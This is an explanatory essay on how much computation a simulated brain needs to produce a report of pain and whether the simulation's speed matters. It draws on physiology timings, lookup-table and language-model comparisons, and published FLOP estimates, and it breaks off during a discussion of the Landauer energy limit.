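# How much computation a simulated brain needs to report pain, and whether its speed matters

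## What it means to run a brain at a different speed

A person stubs a toe and, about a second later, says "that hurts". In that second, nerves in the toe send signals up the spinal cord, a great many brain cells respond to one another, and muscles in the throat and mouth produce the words. Suppose a computer simulates the same second using a detailed model of this person's brain. The model starts in the same state, receives the same signals from the toe, and produces the same words through a loudspeaker. Depending on its speed, the computer might take a tenth of a second or several thousand years to do this.

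Neuroscientists already run models of this general kind, though so far they model small pieces of brain or use heavily simplified cells. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a machine could feel anything. For neuroscientists, a slow model is mostly a practical problem, because they can run fewer experiments in a day. For anyone who thinks a simulated brain might suffer, speed also makes it unclear how much pain to count. A pain that takes a thousand years to compute could count as a thousand years of pain, one second of it, or none.

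### What a simulation consists of

A brain simulation starts with a state, which is a list of numbers describing the brain at one moment. The list might hold the voltage of every neuron (nerve cell) and the strength of every synapse (the contact through which one neuron affects another). An update rule turns this list, together with whatever signals arrive from outside, into the list for a moment slightly later. How much later is the time step. The program applies the rule, replaces the old list with the new one, and repeats. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a brain into software, write the scheme as two equations:

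x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the state, I is the input, f is the update rule, and O is the output, which a function g reads off the state. For the stubbed toe, I is the signals arriving from the nerves and O is the commands to the speech muscles. The variable t counts steps of simulated time, and wall-clock time does not appear in the equations. It therefore helps to speak of a biological second, meaning one second in the life of the simulated brain, however long the machine takes to compute it.

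Real neurons change continuously, so simulating them in steps is an approximation. The most common method, described in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, updates every neuron at each tick of a simulated clock and then checks which have crossed the threshold for firing. These neurons send a spike, a brief electrical pulse, to the neurons they connect to. A widely used model of a small patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds or less, or at least 10,000 steps per biological second.

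What goes on the list depends on the simulation's level of detail, which someone also has to choose. The level of detail is the smallest kind of part that the simulation represents. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from whole modules of thought, through networks of spiking neurons, the electrical behaviour of stretches of membrane and the concentrations of proteins, down to single molecules and quantum interactions. A finer simulation has a longer list, and it also needs shorter steps because smaller parts usually change faster. Nobody knows which level is fine enough. The answers to an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap centred between spiking networks and the chemistry inside cells, though some participants chose coarser or finer levels.

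A program can also produce the right words without modelling a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but it lacks the causal structure of the brain that produced the diary, so its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary would most likely be made up. Most people use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but they reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and use "simulation" for models that match only the outputs. The machine that computes the second after the stubbed toe is an emulation in this strict sense, and the puzzle about its speed would be much less interesting if it only matched the brain's outputs.

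A simulation of "the same second" need not match the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state can grow until the simulation and the brain behave differently. Brains are noisy anyway, so it is reasonable to require only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The computed second is then one that this brain could easily have had.

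### The slowdown factor

People discussing the speed of a simulated brain can easily confuse three quantities. One is the number of operations the simulation needs for each biological second, which depends on the brain, the level of detail and the method of calculation. Another is the number of operations the machine performs per second of clock time. The third is the clock time the whole simulation takes. Operations are usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second.

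The trouble is that the first two quantities both come out as "operations per second", although the second in one case belongs to the brain and in the other to the wall clock. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown factor:

slowdown factor = operations per biological second ÷ operations the machine achieves per clock second

The operations cancel and leave clock seconds per biological second. Above 1, the simulation runs slower than a brain. Below 1, it runs faster.

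For example, suppose a toy brain has ten neurons, a time step of one hundredth of a second, and an update rule that takes one operation per neuron per step. If spikes take no computation, one biological second takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 operations. A machine that does 10 operations a second needs 100 seconds of clock time, so the slowdown factor is 100. A machine that does 5,000 operations a second finishes in a fifth of a second, a factor of 0.2. Halving the time step doubles the number of operations to 2,000 and raises the factor on the slower machine to 200, although neither the brain nor the machine has changed. In a realistic model, spikes take computation too. Brette and colleagues count the computation for a biological second as all the updates plus the delivery of every spike to every neuron that receives it.

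A machine too slow to simulate a brain in real time can therefore still simulate it more slowly, if its memory can hold the brain's state. When people say that a brain "needs" a certain number of FLOP/s, they assume that the simulation should run in real time.

Computational neuroscientists call this measure the "real-time factor". *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the clock time a simulation takes divided by the model time it covers, and *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the same ratio. Senk and colleagues compare many simulations of the cortical patch mentioned above, which has about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. The factor was 20 in one study that used a computer built from SpiNNaker chips, which are designed for brain models, and 1 a year later with the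 same type of chip and better software. A cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips has since reduced it to 0.05, twenty times faster than the tissue. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports a factor of 65 for a simulation at the scale of a whole human brain, with much simplified neurons.

The drop from 20 to 1 also shows why the formula has to use the operations a machine achieves rather than the figure on its specification sheet, which can be far higher. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip can do arithmetic fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes. For mammalian brains in general, they name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing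 power.

"Speedup" is a different ratio. It is the time a job takes when a machine does everything in sequence, divided by the time it takes when many processors share the work. If ten of the slow processors shared the toy brain and lost no time in communication, they would finish in 10 seconds. That is a speedup of 10 over one processor, but the simulation still runs ten times slower than the brain.

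### Whether the computation is enough

This arithmetic does not settle whether anything in the machine feels pain. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever carries it out. On this view, a chip that performs the relevant computation has the pain, just as the neurons do. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) adopts a stronger version, on which the right computation is also necessary for consciousness, and calls the view mainstream in philosophy of mind but not the consensus. Computational functionalism is narrower than functionalism in general. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a functionalist holds that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on its material, but might deny that this organisation is a computation.

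A common objection is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) addresses this objection and surveys more developed ones. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rule never amounts to understanding. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, so a computer could match a brain function for function and still lack its experience. Kanai and Ma answer that calling something a simulation does not show that it lacks consciousness, and that a critic has to name the structure it fails to realise. They acknowledge that this reply works only if consciousness depends on causal and computational organisation. They also require the machine's physical states to follow the computation across the whole range of possible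 inputs, including ones that never arrive, so a recording of the toe-stubbing second would not qualify, however exact.

Some statements of functionalism include a speed requirement. *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes a "theoretical" claim about a perfect simulation down to the atoms from a "practical" claim about a coarser simulation on a computer that fits on Earth. Only the practical claim requires the program to compute each simulated second in a second or less. This requirement seems to be part of what makes the claim practical, since the essay doesn't argue that a slower simulation would lose the experience. Whether it would may depend on how the simulation is slowed.

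### Slowing everything, or taking turns

A simulation can be slow in two ways. Uniform slowing means slowing every process in a system, and its inputs, by the same factor, which preserves their order and relative timing. A reader's comment on the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* illustrates this with uniform speeding up. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one of them the signals travel twice as fast, the gaps between firings are half as long, and the whole sequence takes half the time. A photograph of the faster brain at any instant would match a photograph of the slower one at some point in its life.

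A slowed brain goes through the same second of activity only if its inputs slow down along with it. Suppose the toe presses against the door frame for a twentieth of a second. A brain slowed a hundredfold but wired to an ordinary toe would receive that pressure as a tap of half a millisecond, and might well never report "that hurts".

Serial execution means computing simultaneous brain events one after another. On the machine that does 10 operations a second, the processor updates the toy brain's ten neurons in order. One pass takes a second of clock time and moves the brain forward by a hundredth of a second of biological time. Halfway through the pass, five neurons have their new values and five still have their old ones, and this mixture doesn't correspond to any moment of the brain being simulated.

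The mixture does not affect the result, because each update reads from the old list, so the order in which neurons are updated does not matter. Brette and colleagues give a physical reason why this can be exact. Signals take time to travel, so if the time step is shorter than the shortest delay between any two neurons, nothing one neuron does during a step can reach another before the step ends. Someone who saw the list only at the end of each pass could not tell serial execution from ten slow neurons working in parallel. The slowdown factor does not distinguish the two cases either, since it would be 100 both for the single processor and for ten physical neurons that each ran a hundred times slower than normal.

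Working simulators combine parallel and serial processing. In one run of the cortical patch that Senk and colleagues describe, a computer's 128 processor cores worked in parallel, each updating its roughly 700 neurons in turn. BrainScaleS, an experimental system they also cover, has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron and runs ten thousand times faster than biology. This is close to a uniform change of speed, although so far only a scaled-down version of the patch fits on the system.

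For a functionalist who defines a computation as a sequence of states and the transitions between them, neither kind of slowness changes anything important. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen objections to conscious digital machines, including the objection that physical time constrains experience. They note that requirements on timing, parallelism or synchrony would conflict with computational functionalism as strictly defined, because computer scientists usually define algorithms without them, but arguably not with its spirit. Someone could accept that a uniformly slowed brain is in pain and still doubt that there is pain when a single processor does the calculations one at a time, or when a clerk does them with pencil and paper. Vasco Grilo, in *The pen and paper argument against computational functionalism*, rejects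 the whole view because he cannot see how any set of simple logical operations could be conscious at any speed. An argument that covers only uniform slowing gives him no reason to change his mind.

The stubbed toe raises three questions. One is how much computation it takes to simulate the second between hitting the door frame and reporting the pain, at each level of detail that might matter. Another is how fast actual machines, or people, could do that computation. The last is moral. If simulating that second takes a year, does the slowness change whether there is any pain in it, or how much that pain should count compared with ordinary pain?

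## What a report of pain requires in a brain and in a machine

A pain report is any utterance or other signal by which a system says that it is in pain, whatever produces it. When someone stubs a toe and says "that hurts", the report comes at the end of a chain of events that physiologists have timed quite closely. The timings show how long a stretch of brain activity a simulation has to cover. A machine can make the same report with almost no computation, so the computation needed to produce the words should be estimated separately from the computation needed to simulate the brain activity behind them.

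### From the toe to the cortex

The toe contains the endings of nociceptors, nerve cells that fire when something damages the body or is about to. Each nociceptor has a long fibre that runs up the leg to the spinal cord. Thick fibres carry signals faster than thin ones, and fibres with a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulation, carry them faster than bare ones. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a speed of about 15 metres per second for A-delta fibres, which have a thin sheath. C fibres, which have no sheath, carry signals at about 1 metre per second. A single injury can therefore cause two pains, a sharp one from the A-delta fibres and a later, burning one from the C fibres.

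The gap is easiest to notice in the foot. *Single and double pain responses to individually titrated ultra-short laser stimulation* (Sellgren Engskov, Troilius Rubin and Åkeson, 2019) estimates that the fibres run 80 to 100 centimetres from the sole to the lower spinal cord. Over 90 centimetres, a signal takes about 60 milliseconds at A-delta speed and 900 milliseconds at C speed. The researchers fired very short laser pulses at volunteers' soles. Of the 42 people whose results they analysed, 29 consistently felt two pains, one straight away and one at least a second later, and another nine only ever felt the delayed pain. People who did not consistently feel both had generally received weaker pulses, which fits with C fibres responding to less heat than A-delta fibres.

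A door frame presses on the toe rather than heating it, and the signal for painful pressure can travel faster than the one for heat. *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors* (Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from single nerve fibres in volunteers' arms. Some of these fibres did not respond to a soft brush but fired more and more as a probe pressed harder. They conducted at about 48 metres per second, as fast as the fibres for touch, although the team could measure the speed of only three. At that speed, a signal from the toe would reach the spinal cord in about 20 milliseconds. When the team stimulated one such fibre electrically once a second, the participant felt a sharp, stinging pain in the patch of skin that the fibre serves. The same group had reported similar sensations before. If one fibre is enough, a simulated brain may need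 very little input to produce a pain report.

In *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization*, Chen, Thorell and colleagues (2026) tested what the fast fibres do. They studied a person who lacks thickly insulated fibres and healthy volunteers whose thickly insulated fibres they had temporarily blocked. In both cases, a painful poke did not trigger the withdrawal reflex and hurt less than usual. The spinal cord can produce this reflex without the brain, so the foot may jerk away from the door frame before a signal reaches the cortex. A simulation of the brain alone would omit this reflex, but the reflex isn't a report of pain.

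Other neurons carry the signal from the spinal cord up to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and from there it spreads to several areas of cortex. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the resulting voltage changes, which are called laser-evoked potentials when the stimulus is a laser pulse. Jin and colleagues recorded them in 202 people. The earliest response to the A-delta signal came 150 to 170 milliseconds after a pulse to the hand and 180 to 200 milliseconds after a pulse to the foot. The earliest response to the C signal came at 710 to 730 milliseconds for the hand and 1,100 to 1,120 milliseconds for the foot. The foot's extra delay is about 30 milliseconds for A-delta fibres and 390 for C fibres. At the speeds given above, both delays correspond to roughly 40 centimetres of additional fibre.

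These times may be slightly too long for a stubbed toe. Few of the fast pressure fibres that Chen and colleagues examined in mice responded to heat, so a laser probably fails to activate most of them. Signals carried by these fibres would take about 40 milliseconds less to travel through the leg.

### From the cortex to the words

The brain starts to respond to a painful stimulus within a fraction of a second. Tiemann, Hohn and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct patterns of brain activity mediate perceptual and motor and autonomic responses*, gave 51 volunteers painful laser pulses on the left hand. In separate runs, the volunteers rated the pain, released a button as fast as they could, or did nothing while sensors measured changes in sweating. Three brain waves followed each pulse, at about 160, 190 and 300 milliseconds. On average, people released the button 346 milliseconds after the strongest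 pulses and 375 milliseconds after the weakest.

In the team's statistical analysis, the two later waves helped to account for the higher pain ratings that followed a stronger pulse, while the earliest wave helped to account for the increased sweating and faster movement. Tiemann and colleagues conclude that feeling a pain, moving because of it and sweating are partly independent processes, so the body can respond before the pain is felt. In a further run where people did everything at once, the pattern was similar but the effects were no longer statistically significant. The later waves are also not specific to pain. Jin and colleagues note that similar waves follow sudden stimuli to other senses and largely reflect how much a stimulus stands out.

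Speech takes longer than releasing a button. Most of what researchers know about its timing comes from picture-naming experiments. *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* (Jodzio, Piai and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard timetable for someone who starts to speak 600 milliseconds after a picture appears. The person recognises the picture within 200 milliseconds and selects a word by 275. The sounds of the word are available by 355 milliseconds, and the speaker has arranged them into syllables by 455. Preparing the muscle movements takes the remaining 145 milliseconds. On this timetable, the person starts to speak about 400 milliseconds after recognising the picture.

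Jodzio and colleagues checked the order of these stages by disrupting small areas of cortex with magnetic pulses at different moments. Areas towards the back of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, mattered early, and later a frontal area mattered too. The result is not very clean, because people differ in how fast they speak and the discomfort of the pulses can itself affect performance. The 600 milliseconds is only a typical value. Average naming times in the studies they compare run from about 450 to 620 milliseconds, and *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies* reports averages far above 1,000 milliseconds in some groups of people.

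Saying "that hurts" takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds once speech begins. The phrase has two syllables, and *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* gives an average of 4 to 5 syllables per second for spontaneous speech.

### How long a stretch to simulate

*Peripheral and Central Determinants of a Nociceptive Reaction*, a study of rats, treats the time an animal takes to react to a painful stimulus as the sum of successive delays. Adding delays in the same way gives a rough timetable for the stubbed toe, counted from the impact. In the hand, the last of the large waves peaks about 0.15 seconds after the first response, or slightly later, for both kinds of pain, and the same is assumed for the foot. Preparing the words then takes 0.4 seconds, and saying them takes 0.45.

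| Stage | Sharp pain | Burning pain |
|---|---|---|
| First response in the cortex | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Last large wave | 0.35 s | 1.25 s |
| Speech begins | 0.75 s | 1.65 s |
| "That hurts" ends | 1.2 s | 2.1 s |

The timetable assumes that each stage waits for the one before it, which the results from Tiemann and colleagues make doubtful. *Startling speech* also reports that a phrase prepared in advance can begin about 75 milliseconds after a startling sound, so a quick "ow" might come well before 0.75 seconds. A slow or surprised speaker might take twice as long. The interval between the impact and the end of the report is therefore about a second, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of two in each direction.

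The burning pain reaches the cortex only as the person finishes saying "that hurts", so the words must refer to the sharp pain. A simulation that stopped at the last word would leave out nearly all of the burning pain and anything the person feels in the toe over the next hour. To include a report of the burning pain as well, the simulation would need to cover about two seconds of biological time.

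The simulation could start when the signals from the leg reach the brain, because they can be supplied as input. For the sharp pain, this shortens the simulated period by less than a tenth of a second. For the burning pain, it could remove about one second out of two, but the starting state would then have to include the effects of the sharp pain, which someone would have to measure or compute first. One biological second is a convenient unit for estimating the computation required, which grows in proportion to the length of time simulated.

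### Which parts of the brain the report needs

Jin and colleagues traced the responses to pain to the primary somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body surface. Other sources were in and around the insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This list is probably too short, because the researchers fitted a model with exactly four sources, a number they took from earlier studies. The model left only 1 to 10 per cent of the scalp pattern unexplained for the early responses, but it couldn't have revealed a fifth source. Tiemann and colleagues also mention motor and prefrontal cortex and several structures below the cortex.

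Speaking involves more of the brain. The left temporal lobe helps select a word and find its sounds, the left frontal lobe helps arrange the syllables, and motor cortex on both sides helps prepare the movements. The commands then pass through the brainstem, which also keeps the person awake. Deleting the visual areas from a simulation amounts to giving the simulated person a sudden brain injury, because those areas constantly exchange signals with the rest of the cortex. This is so even though vision itself seems unnecessary for reporting pain, since people can report a stubbed toe in the dark.

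Leaving out the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head beneath the main part of the cortex, would remove more neurons from a simulation than leaving out any other part of the brain. It holds about 69 billion of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, while the cerebral cortex holds about 16 billion. It is best known for adjusting the timing and accuracy of movements, including those of speech. A few people have grown up without a cerebellum and still learned to talk, often late and with slurred speech, so a human brain can produce a pain report without one.

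But these people's brains had years to adapt. Some children stop speaking for weeks or months after surgeons remove a tumour from the cerebellum, and a simulated adult whose cerebellum suddenly vanished might stop speaking too. A programmer could avoid this by replacing the cerebellum with a much simpler program that sends the rest of the brain roughly normal signals. That might preserve the report, but it is harder to say whether it would preserve the pain, because the cerebellum often becomes active in brain-imaging studies of pain and nobody knows whether it contributes to the feeling. A low estimate of the computation needed for the report can reasonably leave the cerebellum out, but an estimate for the pain itself should include it. Leaving it out would remove about four fifths of the neurons, though how much it would reduce the computation depends on how one counts the connections between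 them.

### What the words cost without a brain

The words in a report of pain contain very little information. *Professional or Amateur?* estimates that speech conveys about 35 to 40 bits per second across languages, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, half a second of speech conveys at most 20 bits. A one-line program such as `print("that hurts")` puts the words on a screen with very little processing, most of which goes into displaying the letters.

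This program prints the same words whether or not anything has happened to a toe. A program of three or four lines could instead read a pressure sensor in an artificial toe, compare the reading with a threshold, and print "that hurts" only when the pressure is high enough to do damage. Its report would be accurate about the toe and have the right kind of cause, but it would still take only a handful of operations, and hardly anyone would say that the program is in pain.

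A longer conversation might be a better test, since a person in pain can also say where it hurts and whether it is getting worse. However, in his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass such a test without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length in advance. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the one it is having and prints the next line. Block argued that this machine has no intelligence of its own, however good its answers are. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

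The size of such a table is easy to work out. Suppose the conversation uses 27 symbols, the letters and a space, and runs to 2,000 characters. With six characters to a word and two words per second, that is a little under three minutes of talk. The number of possible texts is

27^2000 = 10^(2000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^2863

A table with an entry for each of them could not exist, since the universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But looking up a reply in it would take almost no computation. A program could read the text so far one character at a time, taking one of 27 branches at each character. After at most 2,000 steps, it would reach the right entry and print the reply stored there.

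Nobody could build the table, but Block needed it only to be possible, because he wanted to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things. Filling in the table would also take a great deal of work, since somebody would have to decide what a person would say in each conversation. If they did this by simulating a brain through every conversation, there might be a lot of pain while they filled in the table, whereas looking up an answer afterwards would be closer to playing a recording.

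Vasco Grilo, who used the pen-and-paper argument against computational functionalism, thinks that a lookup table of this kind would have practically no consciousness. He holds that consciousness depends on the algorithm and its physical implementation rather than on which outputs follow which inputs. A functionalist can agree about the algorithm without agreeing about the physical implementation. The table and the brain use different algorithms, so someone who thinks that a brain simulation feels pain can consistently deny that the table does.

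Large language models are a practical way to get similar conversations at a moderate cost. Such a model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training has adjusted, and many models use only some of them, the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, this gives

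2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

A sentence of ten tokens, such as a short description of a sore toe, therefore takes about 10^12 FLOP. Reading the other person's message takes about as much computation per token as writing the reply, so a prompt of 100 tokens would add about 10^13 FLOP.

The figure also leaves out training, whose role is similar to that of filling in the table. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If this model had trained on ten trillion tokens, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer does this computation once, and every conversation the model has then relies on the result.

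The same complaint about a toe can thus take a handful of operations, a few thousand steps through a table, or 10^12 FLOP to produce, and a brain simulation needs far more than any of these. The words hardly differ, so the differences in computation must come from the processes that produce them. If pain depends on those processes, we can't infer how much computation pain requires from how much the words require. This leaves open whether a language model feels anything, but its report is poor evidence that it feels pain, because a model that has learned from what people write about their pains could describe a sore toe convincingly whether or not it felt anything. The figure of 10^12 FLOP would measure the computation needed for pain only if the model's own processing amounted to pain.

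### When pain and report come apart

People, too, can be in pain without reporting it. Babies cannot say they are in pain, and as late as the 1980s some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted newborns could feel pain. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may be unable to describe their pain in words. Patients with locked-in syndrome are awake but almost completely paralysed. Many can still report pain by blinking in answer to questions, but those who lose control of their eyes cannot report anything.

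Carers in such cases rely on other signs. *Can the Vocal Expression of Intellectually Disabled Individuals Be Used* cites interviews in which caregivers said that 80 to 90 per cent of the people they looked after moaned, whined or cried when in pain. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a review of earlier studies, lists quietness as well as complaints, verbal aggression and repeated requests for help, so two patients might react to the same pain in opposite ways.

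Brian Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, raises a related doubt about using speech as a standard. He had proposed that two versions of a mind deserve equal moral weight if the mind cannot tell from the inside which version it is. In 2016 he asked what "tell" means. If it means making a correct statement, people with severe aphasia cannot do it. They could press a button instead, but some people cannot move. Others might not even control their own thoughts and yet have something like the beginnings of the relevant thought. Tomasik finds no sharp cutoff among these cases, and he wonders whether smaller processes within a brain might count as well.

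His question was about telling minds apart, but it also applies to reporting pain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's equations, the function that produces the output only reads the state of the brain. If someone deleted it, every later state of the simulated brain would be the same, given the same inputs. The simulated person would be like a paralysed patient, with all the brain activity that normally leads to saying "that hurts" but no way to say it. If there was pain before the deletion, a functionalist has no reason to think it has gone.

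However, people hear and feel themselves speak, so the report becomes part of the brain's input and can affect what happens next. *What can speech tell us about pain?* mentions experiments in which saying "ow" or swearing made pain less intense. If anything, the silenced person might be in slightly more pain than the one who can speak.

Reports can also occur without the pain they describe, as when an actor pretends to be hurt. According to *Can the Vocal Expression of Intellectually Disabled Individuals Be Used*, listeners rated simulated cries as more painful when they were louder and higher-pitched. Tomasik gives the example of a recording of a crying baby, which sounds awful although nobody nearby needs help.

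An actor's report of pain is false, but people with pain asymbolia are sincere when they say they feel pain without minding it. This rare condition most often follows damage to the insula or nearby cortex. People who have it let experimenters stick needles in them and show no distress. Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, discusses the condition in a review of work by the philosopher S. Benjamin Fink. Fink also quotes a woman whose constant pain was treated with a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes. Years later she said the pain was still there: "In fact, it's still agonising. But I don't mind."

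Fink concludes that pain is a sensation and suffering is a separate emotional response to it, and that only the suffering is bad. The blog's author is not convinced, because most people use "pain" for something unpleasant by definition, and patients with such unusual experiences may not mean quite the same thing by it. Or the patients may feel pain but no longer feel that it is theirs, much as one can know about somebody else's pain without being hurt by it. The disagreement is partly about words, and on either interpretation someone can sincerely report pain while missing whatever normally makes it matter to them.

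This affects how much of the brain to include in an estimate. Suppose a programmer wanted the simulation that needed the least computation to say "that hurts" when its toe hit a door frame, and removed every part that the report didn't require. The insula might be one of those parts. Without it, the simulation would still detect the damage and report it, but it might be simulating someone with pain asymbolia, who would say that the toe hurt but that they didn't mind.

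## How many operations a second of brain activity takes

Nobody knows how much of the brain a simulation could leave out without losing the pain, so it is safest to count the operations for the whole brain. Published estimates for simulating one second of brain activity range from about 10^12 to 10^30 operations, excluding simulations that track single molecules. Researchers roughly agree on how many neurons the brain has, but they disagree much more about how much of the activity inside them a simulation has to compute.

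### Counting spikes at synapses

The usual estimate counts the work of delivering spikes, because the brain has thousands of synapses for each neuron. This gives

FLOP per biological second = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate numbers like these for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The table's low and high values come from his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The middle values are their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

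| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP per biological second | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

At 1 FLOP per spike, the simulation just adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to the receiving neuron's running total. At 100 FLOP, it can also model more complicated effects, such as one that rises and fades over several milliseconds.

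The high total is ten thousand times the low one. The FLOP per spike accounts for a factor of 100, and the number of synapses and the firing rate account for a factor of 10 each. Better measurements could narrow the ranges for the number of synapses and the firing rate. The FLOP per spike is harder to settle, because it depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a simulation can safely ignore.

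Older estimates often assumed higher firing rates. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second, where one operation is one spike arriving at one synapse. At 100 FLOP per operation, the total would be 10^18 FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1998 estimate that assumed 100 spikes per second and came to 10^17 operations.

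The formula doesn't include the work of updating the neurons themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom list the number of operations needed for several neuron models, taken from a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. The simplest is the integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. It takes about 5 FLOP to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 1,200. For 10^11 neurons, the simplest model therefore needs 5 × 10^14 FLOP per biological second, and Hodgkin-Huxley needs 1.2 × 10^17.

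The high estimate in the table is therefore about enough for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, but the low one is too small for even the simplest neurons if the program updates them every millisecond. To get down to 10^13, a program would have to skip neurons that are receiving no spikes, or treat groups of neurons as one. A more realistic neuron model doesn't necessarily need more computation, though. Izhikevich's own model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and, without representing the ions, reproduces 21 features of real firing patterns, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley.

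Counting by synapse also shows that leaving out the cerebellum would save little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cerebellum model, based on anatomical measurements, with 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 80 per neuron. Those synapses make up between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the brain's total. Removing the cerebellum would save about four fifths of the computation needed to update neurons, but almost none of the computation needed to deliver spikes.

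### Carlsmith's other methods and his conclusion

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, because it models the brain's mechanisms. He also considers a functional method, which starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computation they need to cover the whole brain. A common example is the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain has between a thousand and a million times the retina's weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, depending on which is compared, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

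However, the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal when something expected fails to appear. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more closely seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith does not trust these figures much, because nobody has shown that the networks use computation efficiently.

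Comparing the visual cortex with an image-recognition network gives a lower estimate. A network that recognises objects in photographs about as well as people do on a standard test uses around 10^9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures per second, roughly a human pace, it would need 10^10 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But this estimate leaves out everything else the visual cortex does, and such networks make mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low.

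The two remaining methods are a limit method, based on the brain's energy supply, and a communication method, based on how much information its cells send each other. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and does not vouch for its results.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. At real-time speed, 10^15 FLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP per biological second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar estimate, based on comparing AI systems with parts of the brain, that machines capable of 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic capacity.

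Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, and compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would do, but a better design might use fewer. So he is not claiming that a machine must perform 10^15 FLOP/s, or that the brain itself does. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

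### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for one basic step of ordinary computing. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

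1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

Dividing the brain's power by this amount gives

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

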